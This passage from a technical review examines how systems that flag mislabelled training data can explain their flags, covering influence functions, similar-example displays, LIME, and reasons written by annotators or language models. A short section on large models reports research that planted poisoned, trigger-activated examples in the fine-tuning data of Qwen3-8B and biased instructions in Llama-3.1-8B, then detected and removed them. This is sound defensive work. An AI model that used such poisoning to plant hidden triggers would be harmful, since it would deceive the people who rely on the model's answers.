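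Top Fisher also did better than an influence function that approximates the Hessian with *LiSSA*, an iterative method. The test measured how often the five or ten highest-ranked counter-examples were mislabelled. Teso and colleagues gave LiSSA up to 1,000 iterations instead of its usual 10 and saw no substantial improvement. The full Fisher matrix did better still, but is hard to store and invert. The test measures how well a method finds errors in the training set, not whether the examples make good explanations. A method that does well on it will often show the supervisor mislabelled counter-examples, which undermine the flag.

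The supplement gives the training settings but does not describe how the researchers simulated relabelling. They had the original labels, so a program could have restored the right one whenever CINCER queried an example. Such a simulated supervisor would never overcorrect or undercorrect, or mistake a correct counter-example for proof that the new label is wrong. If the experiments worked this way, the results are closer to an upper bound on how well human supervisors would do than to a prediction. Teso and colleagues report no human participants and did not measure trust.

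### Outliers and relative influence

Influence functions tend to select odd examples. The reason is easiest to see in the last layer of a classifier, where the gradient is the model's prediction error multiplied by its internal representation of the image. If we ignore the Fisher matrix, a candidate's score is then the similarity between the two images' representations multiplied by how strongly their prediction errors oppose each other. Li and colleagues derive a general version of this factorisation for gradient-based scores.

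For the doubtful digit recorded as "1", the errors are 0.70 for "7" and 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for "1". Compare two earlier images labelled "7", both equally similar to it. The classifier fits one of them well, with probabilities of 0.95 for "7" and 0.03 for "1", so the errors are −0.05 and 0.03. It fits the other badly, with 0.30 for "7" and 0.60 for "1", so the errors are −0.70 and 0.60. Ignoring the other digits, the conflict between errors comes to:

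well-fitted "7": −[(0.70 × −0.05) + (−0.75 × 0.03)] ≈ 0.06

badly fitted "7": −[(0.70 × −0.70) + (−0.75 × 0.60)] = 0.94

The badly fitted "7" scores about 16 times as high. It may really be a "1", which the supervisor should see, or it may be a strange but genuine "7", which will make a puzzling explanation. The well-fitted "7" would show most clearly what the classifier has learned, but it is unlikely to appear.

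Barshan and colleagues measured this tendency. They trained a logistic regression model on MNIST and, for each of 10,000 test images, found the training example with the most influence in favour of the image's label. Only 2,704 different training examples came up, and the model gave their recorded labels an average probability of 0.17. The method was therefore using the same atypical examples to explain many unrelated digits. The researchers argue that such explanations may undermine the user's trust. That loss of trust would not be justified in the sense used here, because it would reflect how the method selects examples rather than how good the model is.

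Their remedy, RelatIF, divides an example's influence on one case by a measure of its effect on the whole model. One version divides by the length of the shift in parameters that the example produces. Another divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself, which is gₖᵀ F⁻¹ gₖ when F is the Fisher matrix. In the two-parameter case this reverses the choice:

| Candidate | Original score | Influence on itself | Relative score |
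|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.78 / √0.50 ≈ 1.10 |
| C | 0.92 | 1.30 | 0.92 / √1.30 ≈ 0.81 |

C originally ranked first because it has a large effect on the model in general. Once the calculation adjusts for this general effect, A has the more specific conflict with the suspicious example.

On MNIST, this version of RelatIF selected 8,776 different training examples for the 10,000 test images, and the average probability of their labels was 0.94. The examples still affected the loss on the images they explained. When Barshan and colleagues removed the top choice for each of 100 images and retrained, the loss on the image changed by 0.0086, compared with 0.0106 for ordinary influence. The overall change in loss across the training set was less than a tenth of the change for ordinary influence.

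When a model that guesses the language of a surname classified "Vasyukov" as Russian, ordinary influence explained the prediction with Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". RelatIF instead returned "Gasyukov", "Tzarakov" and other names ending in "kov".

RelatIF seems the better choice for explaining a suspicion, but it could make CINCER worse at cleaning, because dividing by self-influence lowers the ranking of the high-loss examples that are most likely to be mislabelled. Barshan and colleagues accept that someone debugging a model may want to see these examples, and suggest that a data scientist with a messy dataset could look at these as well as the ones RelatIF favours. CINCER's supervisor also has a messy dataset, so a display could show a typical conflicting example as the explanation and separately present the high-influence one for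 checking.

RelatIF's experiments looked only for training examples that support a prediction, whereas CINCER looks for examples that oppose a recorded label. The claim that RelatIF's selections are more intuitive is the researchers' own judgement, and they left a large user study to others.

### How stable the choice is

The counter-example that conflicts most with the doubtful digit in one training run may not do so in the next. Training a neural network involves random starting values and a random order of examples, so the same dataset can produce different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*.

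In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on part of MNIST, changing only the order of the first two images of a "1". One of these images had a high influence score when the network saw it early and a much lower score when it came later.

Their own method treats influence as a statistical test. It measures how easily one could tell training runs that include an example from runs that leave it out, given the ordinary variation between runs, estimating this from a single run. With 20% of MNIST's labels corrupted, it found on average 3.8% more of the errors than ordinary influence functions did, which is a modest gain. Its greater consistency may matter more for explanations, because a supervisor who sees a different reason each time the system is retrained will have trouble judging any of them.

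Instability is not always severe. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) examines models for tabular data trained on many synthetic tasks. Influence rankings of individual tasks had a stability score of 0.85 across random seeds and saved versions of the model. Summing the influence of tasks from the same generating process raised the score to 0.91. CINCER shows only the top-ranked example, so it doesn't benefit from this kind of averaging. Showing a few of the top-ranked candidates, or describing what they have in common, would probably be more stable.

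A method can also give consistent results and still disagree with other methods. Li and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. They corrupted 20% of the labels in a set of 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then ranked the training examples by how much they were estimated to harm the model's performance on a trusted set of 5,000 clean images. They measured harm in different ways, using the loss on the trusted images, the *logit* (the raw score the network gives the correct label before it computes probabilities), and the *hard margin* (that logit minus the highest raw score of any other label).

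| Method | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with LiSSA | 65% | 49% | 78% |
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |

The figures give the share of wrong labels among the top tenth of each ranking. *TracIn* adds up the similarity between gradients at several points during training, instead of using the final model to estimate the effect of retraining. The measure of harm that worked best for one method worked worst for the other, and the loss, which is the usual default, was best for neither. CINCER's score is also based on the loss. These results come from a different task, with a trusted set that CINCER does not have, but they are a reason to test whether a score more like the margin would find better counter-examples.

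### Influence in large models

The mathematics behind influence functions fits large neural networks poorly, but researchers have found ways to interpret the scores. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an influence score as a measure of how much the trained model responds when a sentence gets more weight, "rather than a direct prediction of retraining without it". Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that influence functions also follow from an analysis of how the range of possible trained models depends on the data, without the usual assumption about the shape of the loss. The CINCER derivation begins by treating a score as a forecast of what would happen in one retraining, and neither result makes that forecast precise.

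Sindlinger and colleagues tested directly whether influential examples have the property they are supposed to explain. They trained GPT-2-type models, small by current standards, on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To study a grammatical pattern, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", they trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the relevant sentences. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right, and looked for the removed sentences among the ten most influential examples for each case.

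Results varied widely by pattern. With the best approximation and the largest model, up to 86% of the top ten examples had the target property for sentences like "there are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, at most 35% did. Computing these scores required comparing a correct and an incorrect version of each test sentence, and such a pair is often unavailable in practice.

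Many of the other influential sentences were loosely relevant. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences in one analysis mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. A supervisor who saw a sentence about Paris that never mentions France might reasonably dismiss it as irrelevant, even if it did affect the model. An influential example can therefore lack pertinence even when it is neither an outlier nor an error.

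The study also found a drawback to normalisation, the general idea behind RelatIF. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length so that extreme examples would not dominate. About 22% of the top sentences for facts were then fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. They used one random seed per model size, so some percentages might change if the study were repeated.

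Switching to another method may produce a completely different explanation. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Some used gradients, as influence functions do, while others used the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately in their rankings of the training data. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and varied by task, but hardly by model. A supervisor's view of why an example looks suspicious could therefore depend on which method the designers chose.

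Influence estimates are better at finding a group of bad examples than at identifying the single most important one. Panda and colleagues planted 50 slanted instructions about Joe Biden in the fine-tuning data of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Their method placed more than 60% of them in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for a standard gradient method.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned another eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on science questions that included poisoned examples, which taught it to give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. The attack worked 80.9% of the time. They then ranked the training examples with TracIn, using the logit of the answer as the measure, removed the top tenth and retrained. The attack's success rate fell to about 5%, and accuracy on clean questions barely changed. The poisoned examples were much harder to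 find when they ranked by the loss on the full response instead.

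## Showing similar examples or the features behind a flag

A counter-example chosen for its influence on the classifier can seem unrelated to the flagged example, because influential examples don't necessarily resemble it. A tool can instead show the supervisor similar examples with their labels, or highlight the words or image regions that affected the classifier's prediction.

### Label Noise in Context

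Desmond, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues (2020), in *Label Noise in Context*, built a tool that shows similar examples for short texts, such as the titles of forum questions. One title asks about an unexpected increase in running ability, and its recorded label is "sports". That label doesn't look wrong until one learns that there is also a "fitness" category. The tool works in three steps:

1. **Flag.** Several classifiers vote on each example. Under the strictest rule, *agreed correction*, the tool flags an example only if all the classifiers reject its label and agree on the same replacement.
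2. **Filter.** The tool finds the five examples most similar to the flagged one. If the recorded label is the most common label among them, it drops the flag.
3. **Show the context.** The supervisor sees the nearest example from the recorded category and the nearest from each proposed category. The next most similar examples from those categories fill any remaining places.

For the running question, the "sports" examples are about scoring in volleyball and having two coaches. The "fitness" examples are about stamina that won't improve and how to set running goals. A supervisor who knows no machine learning can see that the question fits better with the "fitness" examples.

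To measure similarity, the tool turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and compares the directions of two vectors. The vectors can come from a general-purpose sentence encoder (the *feature neighbourhood*) or from the last layer of a neural network trained on all the dataset's recorded labels, including the wrong ones (the *activation neighbourhood*).

Desmond and colleagues tested the filter by planting errors in five datasets. When the errors were random, the activation filter raised the precision of agreed correction (the share of its flags that were correct) from 0.732 to 0.819, which reduced false alarms from about 27 to 18 in every 100 flags. The feature filter raised precision only to 0.753. These figures are averages over many error rates. Precision was lower when there were fewer errors, so a supervisor with a fairly clean dataset should expect a larger share of flags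 to be false alarms.

The researchers also planted more realistic errors by giving examples the most plausible wrong label, as a confused person might. The activation filter still raised precision, from 0.717 to 0.779, but F1 fell from 0.666 to 0.585 because the filter discarded too many correct flags. Estimated from these averages, the share of planted errors the tool found was roughly 62% without the filter and 47% with it, compared with about 66% and 64% for random errors.

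Desmond and colleagues attribute the problem to the network, which learns plausible labelling mistakes and then gives the mislabelled examples the wrong neighbours. The tobacco memos labelled "letter" would probably cause the same problem. A memo's nearest neighbours may be other memos with the same wrong label, and the filter would then drop a correct flag because the labels agree.

### When two categories overlap

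Another forum question, about the existence of a myth, is labelled "history". Its neighbours show that even questions about the history of myths are usually labelled "mythology", so the supervisor can change the label for consistency.

A question from the "health" category is harder. The classifiers propose "fitness", and the neighbouring examples show that both categories already contain questions about when to eat around exercise. If the tool displayed only "probably fitness", the supervisor would probably change that one label and leave the other meal questions divided between the two categories. Seeing the neighbouring examples lets the supervisor recognise that someone has to decide where such questions belong and apply the decision to all of them.

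The tool also has a summary grid that counts the flags for each pair of categories. A large count for "health" and "fitness" would suggest that the boundary between them needs attention before anyone reviews the individual questions. A hired annotator may not have the authority to change that boundary, so the tool would also need a way to report the problem to someone who does.

This kind of display could give a supervisor good reason to trust the dataset less, without suggesting that any annotator was careless. But Desmond and colleagues did not test it on reviewers. They measured the flags and the filter, and supported the display only with worked examples.

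### Similar examples that did not cause the flag

In *Label Noise in Context*, classifiers raise the flags, and an example's neighbours can only cancel them. The classifiers might have flagged the running question even if its neighbour, the question about stamina, had not existed. The stamina question is therefore good evidence about the label but poor evidence about why the tool doubted it. A supervisor who only wants to correct the label may not care, but one who is deciding whether to trust the classifier could be badly misled, because the classifiers can flag an example for a bad reason even when its neighbours are sensible.

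Resemblance is a poor guide to influence as well, as the earlier comparison of two equally similar "7"s showed.

Neighbours can be the real cause of a flag if the tool calculates its score from them. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) describes a method that finds the most similar examples in an auxiliary dataset and calculates the share that have the same label as the example under review. If one in five neighbours were labelled "sports", the running question would score 0.2. The method treats the lowest-scoring examples as errors and gives each the most common label among its neighbours. It makes these changes automatically, but if a tool showed the neighbours to a supervisor instead, they would faithfully explain the score.

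The supervisor would still have to accept the measure of similarity without checking it, since it comes from inside a trained network. Dang and colleagues found that when 10% of labels were wrong at random, mislabelled film reviews often stayed closer to reviews from their true category. They expect this when errors are fairly rare, at around 5–10%.

### Choosing examples to suit the question

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, combine influence with similarity. Their method explains a classifier's prediction with four groups of training examples. If the classifier predicts "7" for the digit recorded as "1", and those are the only two categories, the groups are:

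| Group | Label | Effect on the prediction of "7" |
|---|---|---|
| Support | "7" | Strengthens it |
| Support by contrast | "1" | Strengthens it, by showing what a "1" looks like |
| Oppose | "1" | Weakens it |
| Oppose by contrast | "7" | Weakens it, by showing a different sort of "7" |

AIDE keeps only the examples with unusually strong influence, then picks a small set of them that balances influence, similarity to the case and variety. The groups it displays depend on what the user wants to know. If the user accepts a prediction and wants to understand it, AIDE shows the two supporting groups. For an ambiguous case it shows "support" and "oppose", and for a wrong prediction it shows all four groups.

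A user investigating a wrong prediction can check the supporting examples for wrong labels or a misleading pattern. In one case, the classifier mistook a photograph of a fish for a dog. All the supporting and opposing examples had people in them, which suggested that the classifier associated people with dogs. Other misclassified fish photographs also had people in them. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) reports that people choose a remedy to suit the cause they suspect. Correcting labels makes sense if the data is mislabelled, but it won't stop a classifier from associating people with dogs.

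AIDE was not designed for flags, and it doesn't examine the recorded label of the case it explains. A designer who adapted it would have to choose the user's question carefully, because the supervisor doesn't yet know whether the prediction is right. The display for correct predictions leaves out all the opposing examples, which would make the flag look stronger than it is. The display for ambiguous cases seems fairest.

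AIDE is also good at exposing inconsistent labels. Nematov and colleagues added 110 French messages to a spam dataset and labelled 88 of them as spam and 22 as legitimate. When AIDE explained predictions for other French messages, 99% of its supporting examples followed the majority rule that French messages are spam, and 90% of its opposing examples broke it. RelatIF's figures were only 59% and 25%, because it gives less weight to badly fitted examples, and the inconsistent messages were often among them.

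In a study with 33 volunteers, 88% of the more experienced participants said that AIDE's explanation of a wrong prediction helped them understand it, compared with 67% of the less experienced. The study relied on self-ratings and did not compare AIDE with another method, and even the less experienced participants knew some machine learning.

### Physicians and nearest neighbours

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) provides a better test of what experts do with similar examples. In it, eleven physicians and three medical students judged recordings of single heartbeats, which a model had sorted into one normal and three abnormal categories.

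One interface showed the 50 most similar heartbeats from the training data, with a count of their labels and their traces drawn over one another. A second gave the predicted category, its probability and highlights on the parts of the trace that mattered most according to LIME, a method explained below. A third added an editor to the neighbours, so that participants could stretch a heartbeat, for instance, and see whether its neighbours changed. Each interface presented 12 heartbeats, and the model was wrong about four of them. Participants agreed with the model at these rates:

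| Interface | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LIME highlights | 64% | 73% |
| Neighbours | 70% | 48% |
| Neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% |

The neighbours made participants much less likely to accept a wrong prediction and no less likely to accept a correct one, as appropriate reliance requires. Participants often responded to a wrong prediction by asking for more information about the patient rather than rejecting it outright. With LIME, seven of the 14 persuaded themselves that a correct first impression was wrong. One initially judged a heartbeat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then found features in the trace to justify that classification.

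Seeing similar examples let participants question the model's prediction on medical grounds. In one case, most of the similar heartbeats were normal, but a participant noticed that they had a small bump called a P-wave, which the new heartbeat lacked. The participant correctly concluded that the new heartbeat was abnormal.

The sample is small, and the interfaces differed in more than the style of explanation. The neighbour interface predicted the majority label among the neighbours, so the neighbours determined the answer, unlike those in *Label Noise in Context*. It also showed how much the neighbours' labels disagreed.

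Participants were judging predictions rather than checking training labels, but two of their difficulties would also matter for label cleaning. Some neighbours looked almost identical yet had different labels, because the original annotators had also seen the heartbeats before and after each one, which the participants had not. A supervisor who changed one label to match the other could easily replace a correct label with a wrong one. Other neighbours looked nothing like the new heartbeat, partly because some categories were rare and the model had few good matches for them. Participants did not realise this until Suresh and colleagues explained it afterwards.

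### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, shows which parts of an input affect a classifier's prediction:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random.
3. Record the probability that the classifier gives a chosen label for each copy.
4. Fit a simple linear model to these probabilities, counting copies close to the original more heavily and using only a few parts.
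5. Show the supervisor the weight of each part.

In symbols, if *z* is an altered copy and *z′* lists its parts as 1 for present and 0 for removed, LIME looks for a simple model *g* that makes this sum small:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here *f(z)* is the classifier's probability for the copy, and π(z) shrinks as the copy moves away from the original.

Suppose a classifier gives the running question a probability of 0.70 for "fitness". This falls to 0.30 without the word "running", to 0.60 without "ability", and to 0.20 without both. A linear model fits all four values exactly:

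P("fitness") = 0.20 + 0.40 × running + 0.10 × ability

The weight of 0.40 means that, in copies of this question, including "running" adds 0.40 to the probability of "fitness".

The weights for "fitness" explain only half of a margin flag, because the margin also depends on the probability of "sports", and LIME explains each label separately. The "fitness" weights are 0.40 for "running" and 0.10 for "ability". If the "sports" weights were 0.15 and −0.05, "running" would add 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 to the margin and "ability" would add 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. These contributions are much closer to equal than the "fitness" weights are. If several classifiers voted for the flag, LIME would have to explain each of them.

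### What a weight leaves out

A weight describes the classifier's behaviour and can't establish that the recorded label is wrong. The word "running" reasonably suggests fitness, but many questions about running belong under sports. The weight also doesn't show which training examples produced the association, or whether their labels were right.

Showing the features behind a flag can reveal that the model had a bad reason for it. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated forum posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism category. A supervisor who saw that word listed as the main reason for a flag would have good reason to distrust the classifier, but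 would still have to read the post to decide on its label.

The weights can also misrepresent the classifier. A linear model may fit poorly even close to the original input, and some reasons don't correspond to any part of the input that can be removed. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that calls sepia photographs "retro", which no single patch can explain. They suggest telling users how well the linear model fits. They also consider the method fairly robust to the random choice of copies, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

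Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested whether such highlights reveal wrong labels. They trained one classifier on correctly labelled photographs of birds and dogs, and another after swapping 10% of the labels. They compared the two classifiers' highlights for the same mislabelled photographs. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, including LIME, where 1 means identical, so highlights on a bird's head and wings look much the same whether its label is "bird" or "dog".

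In a separate part of the study, 54 people saw highlights from three other methods and judged whether dog-breed classifiers were fit to sell. They rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. The highlights played little part in their decision. An experiment with a spreadsheet tool tests LIME-based reasons for flags more directly.

### What a lay reader can check

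The displays differ in how much a supervisor can verify without help:

| Display | What the supervisor can check alone | What the supervisor can't check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed label only | Whether it suits the example | Why the tool proposed it |
| Similar examples | Whether they are relevant and their labels consistent | Whether they contributed to the flag |
| AIDE's groups | Whether any supporting example has a wrong label | Whether each example strengthened or weakened the prediction |
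| LIME's words or highlights | Whether the marked parts have anything to do with the category | Whether the weights match the classifier's behaviour |

Some tools require judgements that a lay supervisor can't reasonably make. Teso and colleagues describe one, HILDIF, in which a person must judge whether a training example's influence on a prediction is justified. A physician can recognise an irrelevant heartbeat but has no standard for how much influence a relevant one should have.

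Similar examples are probably the best choice for correcting labels, because they let supervisors use what they already know about the subject. Highlighted words are more useful for finding a shortcut like "Posting", which is easy to miss when reading whole posts. A tool could show both, as long as it indicates whether the similar examples helped to raise the flag.

Even a good set of neighbours can leave out the correct category. *Label Noise in Context* draws its examples only from the recorded category and those that the classifiers propose. If the running question belonged under "health" but no classifier had proposed that category, the supervisor would have to think of it without help.

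## Reasons written by people, rules or language models

A similar example or a highlighted word gives the supervisor evidence, but they have to work out why it makes the training example suspicious. A written reason also explains why, and it can draw on knowledge from outside the dataset, such as the definition of a category or a law of physics. This could help when a label looks odd and the supervisor has to decide whether the annotator made a mistake or read the case differently.

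### Telling an error from a difference of opinion

Such disputes are common in *natural language inference*. In this task, annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true (*entailment*), makes it false (*contradiction*) or leaves it open (*neutral*). A classifier may give a low probability to a slip and to a defensible minority reading alike. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, used the annotators' own reasons to separate the two:

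1. Four annotators independently label 500 items. They can give an item more than one label, and they write a one-sentence reason for each.
2. At least a month later, each annotator sees all the labels and reasons for every item, without names and with their own among them.
3. They judge whether each reason makes sense for its label.
4. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts the reason they wrote for it.

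In one item, the first sentence says that little effort went into converting people in Asia to Christianity, despite the presence of Jesuits. The second says that the Jesuits' presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, on the grounds that both sentences suggest "that the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so a checker who reads this reason can see that the entailment label was a mistake. A checker who saw only the label might have taken it for an unusual reading. The annotator later rejected the label.

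Another item is less clear. In the first sentence, newspaper preprints may cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and in the second they cost up to $5. Two annotators chose neutral, because the first sentence gives no upper limit. A third chose contradiction, because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but withdrew this reason in the second round. Contradiction therefore counts as an error, although a majority vote of the other annotators would have kept it, since two of them still found the reason acceptable.

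The annotators gave 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and removed 129 of them, or about 15%, when they reconsidered their own labels. This rate probably doesn't apply to the task in general, since the items came from a collection chosen for disagreement. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. Agreement between annotators, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 when a majority of their colleagues decided which labels to keep, but that rule removes unpopular views by design.

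Annotators can misjudge their own reasons too. Some stood by reasons that their colleagues rejected, especially for neutral labels. Others may have withdrawn a defensible reading after seeing that they were in the minority, and the procedure would record this as an error.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested which methods could find the 129 errors without the authors' second judgments:

| Method | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
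|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| GPT-3.5's scores for the written reasons | 21 |
| Average probability of the label during training | 24 |
| GPT-4's scores for the written reasons | 46 |
| The other annotators' judgments of the reasons | 47 |

GPT-4, a model from 2023, nearly matched the other annotators. It had access to the reasons, while the method based on training did not. GPT-3.5 also had access to them but did worse than that method, so reasons seem to help only a reader who can judge them.

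### Reasons for every label

Writing and judging the reasons took each annotator about 41 hours. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) gave both jobs to language models, using the same 500 items and four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each of the three possible labels, the models had to write every distinct reason they could find, or abstain if they could not reasonably justify the label.

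The models hardly ever abstained. Three of them gave reasons for practically every label of every item, and the fourth averaged 2.87 labels per item, compared with 1.76 for the human annotators. All four models are old. Newer ones might abstain more often, but they are presumably also better at justifying a wrong label.

Each model then scored its own reasons from 0 to 1 according to how well they supported their labels. It saw them one at a time, alongside its other reasons for the same item, or alongside the reasons from all four models. The average scores were:

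| Model | One reason at a time | With its own other reasons | With all four models' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

A reason that looked convincing alone looked weaker when shown with competing reasons. Some of the drop may have occurred because the last condition showed the model about 42 reasons at once, which could have overwhelmed smaller models.

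Zuo and colleagues counted a label as an error if all its reasons scored below a threshold, which they chose partly by comparison with human labels. Even in the last condition, three of the four models accepted more than two labels per item. The models' scores were also poor at identifying the errors that the human annotators had admitted. The best combination of model and condition placed 31 of these errors among its 100 most suspicious labels. GPT-4 had found 46, but it was scoring reasons written by people.

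To test the effect of cleaning, the researchers also took the human annotations, removed the labels that the models had rejected, and fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the rest. They then compared the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa with the answers of 100 crowd workers on each of 550 other items. Cleaning raised F1 in all 24 combinations of scoring model, condition and fine-tuned model, from 0.584 to as much as 0.642 for BERT and from 0.625 to as much as 0.676 for RoBERTa.

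A second measure, *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, shows how far the predicted spread of answers is from the crowd's. It improved in only one of the 24 combinations. Cleaning apparently made the fine-tuned models better at picking a likely answer but worse at predicting how people's answers would split.

Removing the errors that the human annotators had admitted made both measures worse. The annotators may still have judged their own labels correctly, because the test measures agreement with crowd workers, many of whom may hold a view that a trained annotator would withdraw on reflection.

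### What a fluent reason is worth

A reason is evidence for a flag only if it would be harder to produce for a false alarm. Suppose half of a tool's flags are correct, and a language model can write a convincing reason for all of them, but also for 95% of the false alarms. A supervisor who reads a convincing reason should then raise the probability that the flag is correct from 50% to only

1 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

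If the model could write a convincing reason for 80% of the correct flags and only 20% of the false alarms, the probability would rise to 80%. The supervisor can't judge from the quality of the prose which situation they are in. They would have to know how often the model writes equally good reasons for flagging labels that are right.

The results from Zuo and colleagues suggest that most reasons from a model told to defend a given label are close to the first case. One remedy is to also ask for the best argument for the recorded label and show the two together. The models' scores fell under roughly these conditions, but only experiments on people who read written reasons can show whether supervisors also become more critical. Another is to require reasons that point to something the supervisor can check.

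### Physicians and written critiques

MedCalc-Bench contains about 11,000 questions that ask for a medical score based on a patient's notes. GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes, and scripts calculated the labels. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, audit the 1,047 test labels. Gemini received the notes, the label and a record of how the label was produced. It looked up the scoring rule, compared the extracted facts with the notes and wrote a critique.

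The researchers ran the audit five times and flagged a label as a likely error if at least four runs rejected it. This produced 279 flags, or 26.6% of the test set. In one case, GPT-4 seemed to have confused haemoglobin with albumin and extracted a physiologically impossible value. In another, a script double-counted one component of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Some questions had no valid answer, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. A physician can check such claims against the notes or the published rule without knowing anything about Gemini.

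A physician on the research team reviewed seven flagged cases and agreed with all seven critiques. This is weak evidence, because he selected the cases himself and could see the critiques as he judged, which may have swayed him. Even in a random sample, if only 65% of critiques were right, all seven would be right about one time in twenty.

In the next test, separate copies of Gemini calculated each score from the notes and the question alone, without seeing the critiques. At least 27.3% of the original labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. Three physicians on the team then answered 50 questions on which the original and new labels differed most, without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new label 37 times and the original 10 times.

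The physicians' answers therefore support Gemini's doubts about these labels. They don't show how accurate the original labels are overall, because the 50 questions were the most contentious ones. Only one physician answered each question, and voting would not have removed a mistake that all the copies of Gemini made. The answers are also weak evidence about the critiques, which were not used in this test. A critique can correctly identify a wrong label but be mistaken about the cause of the error.

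Ye and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to notes that leave out information needed for the score, and recommend accepting "unknown" as a correct answer.

The researchers also trained two copies of an eight-billion-parameter model, using the original labels as the reward for one and the corrected labels for the other. On the physicians' 50 questions, the first averaged 38.4% accuracy and the second 51.9%. The gap was smaller on the wider test set, where the two sets of labels mostly agreed.

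### Reasons that name the failed check

A tool can also attach a fixed reason whenever a particular check fails. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, describe such a scheme for data that language models extract from scientific papers. Their own database records how strongly an electric field changes the way various crystals bend light. Each value should carry a link to its paper, page and table cell, along with the original snippet of text. If a check fails, the tool records which one:

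| Check | What can trigger it | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Format and source | The number does not appear in the quoted snippet | Whether a properly recorded number is right |
| Physical law | The crystal's symmetry rules the value out | Errors smaller than the measurement uncertainty |
| Consensus | The value is far from the median of other reports | Cases with fewer than three reports, or a mistake that many papers have copied |
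| Model | A model trained on other records predicts something very different | Whether the value is an error or the material is unusual |

A person handles whatever these checks leave undecided.

The type of reason tells the supervisor how much weight to give it. A physical law can expose a bad value even if only one paper reports it. In one crystal, for instance, a coefficient *d* has to equal another coefficient *e* divided by twice the stiffness *c*:

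d = e / 2c = 5.16 / (2 × 25 × 10⁹) ≈ 103 × 10⁻¹² metres per volt

The database had 10.73 × 10⁻¹², almost ten times too small. The check exposed the error and suggested its cause, a mistake in converting units.

A flag from the model deserves much less weight. When the researchers ran the model check on 232 values that had passed the earlier checks, it flagged 20, and about half of those were legitimate. Manoj and colleagues conclude that such flags should be used to send values to a reviewer, never to delete them.

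The link to the source can settle a case that the reason alone leaves open. The tool once recorded a coefficient of 110 for cadmium telluride, far above any known value. In the paper, "110" was the direction in which the researchers had split the crystal, and the measured coefficient was 15.5.

Reasons of this kind are almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the failed check is what stopped the value, but the check may be too strict or too narrow. In the latest run, the tool stopped 402 of 816 values and gave at least one reason for each. The most common reason was a corrupted, missing or unrecognised label, which applied to 195 values. Some of these labels were errors, but others were just unusual notation.

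The tool also accepted many bad values. Manoj and colleagues checked 112 accepted values from three papers against a reference set and found 30 defective. The symmetry rule had covered only one class of crystal. Extending it to the others and adding a few simple checks caught 21 of the 30. The error rate is probably lower in other papers, because these three were full of dense tables and one was a scan.

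### A correct flag with a wrong reason

A language model can flag a real error and still give a false reason for it. The evidence on how often this happens comes from code review, which is only analogous to checking labels. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on 114 pairs of hardware modules, which are short programs that describe circuits. One module in each pair met its specification and the other had a bug. The models saw one module at a time and gave a verdict with a short reason.

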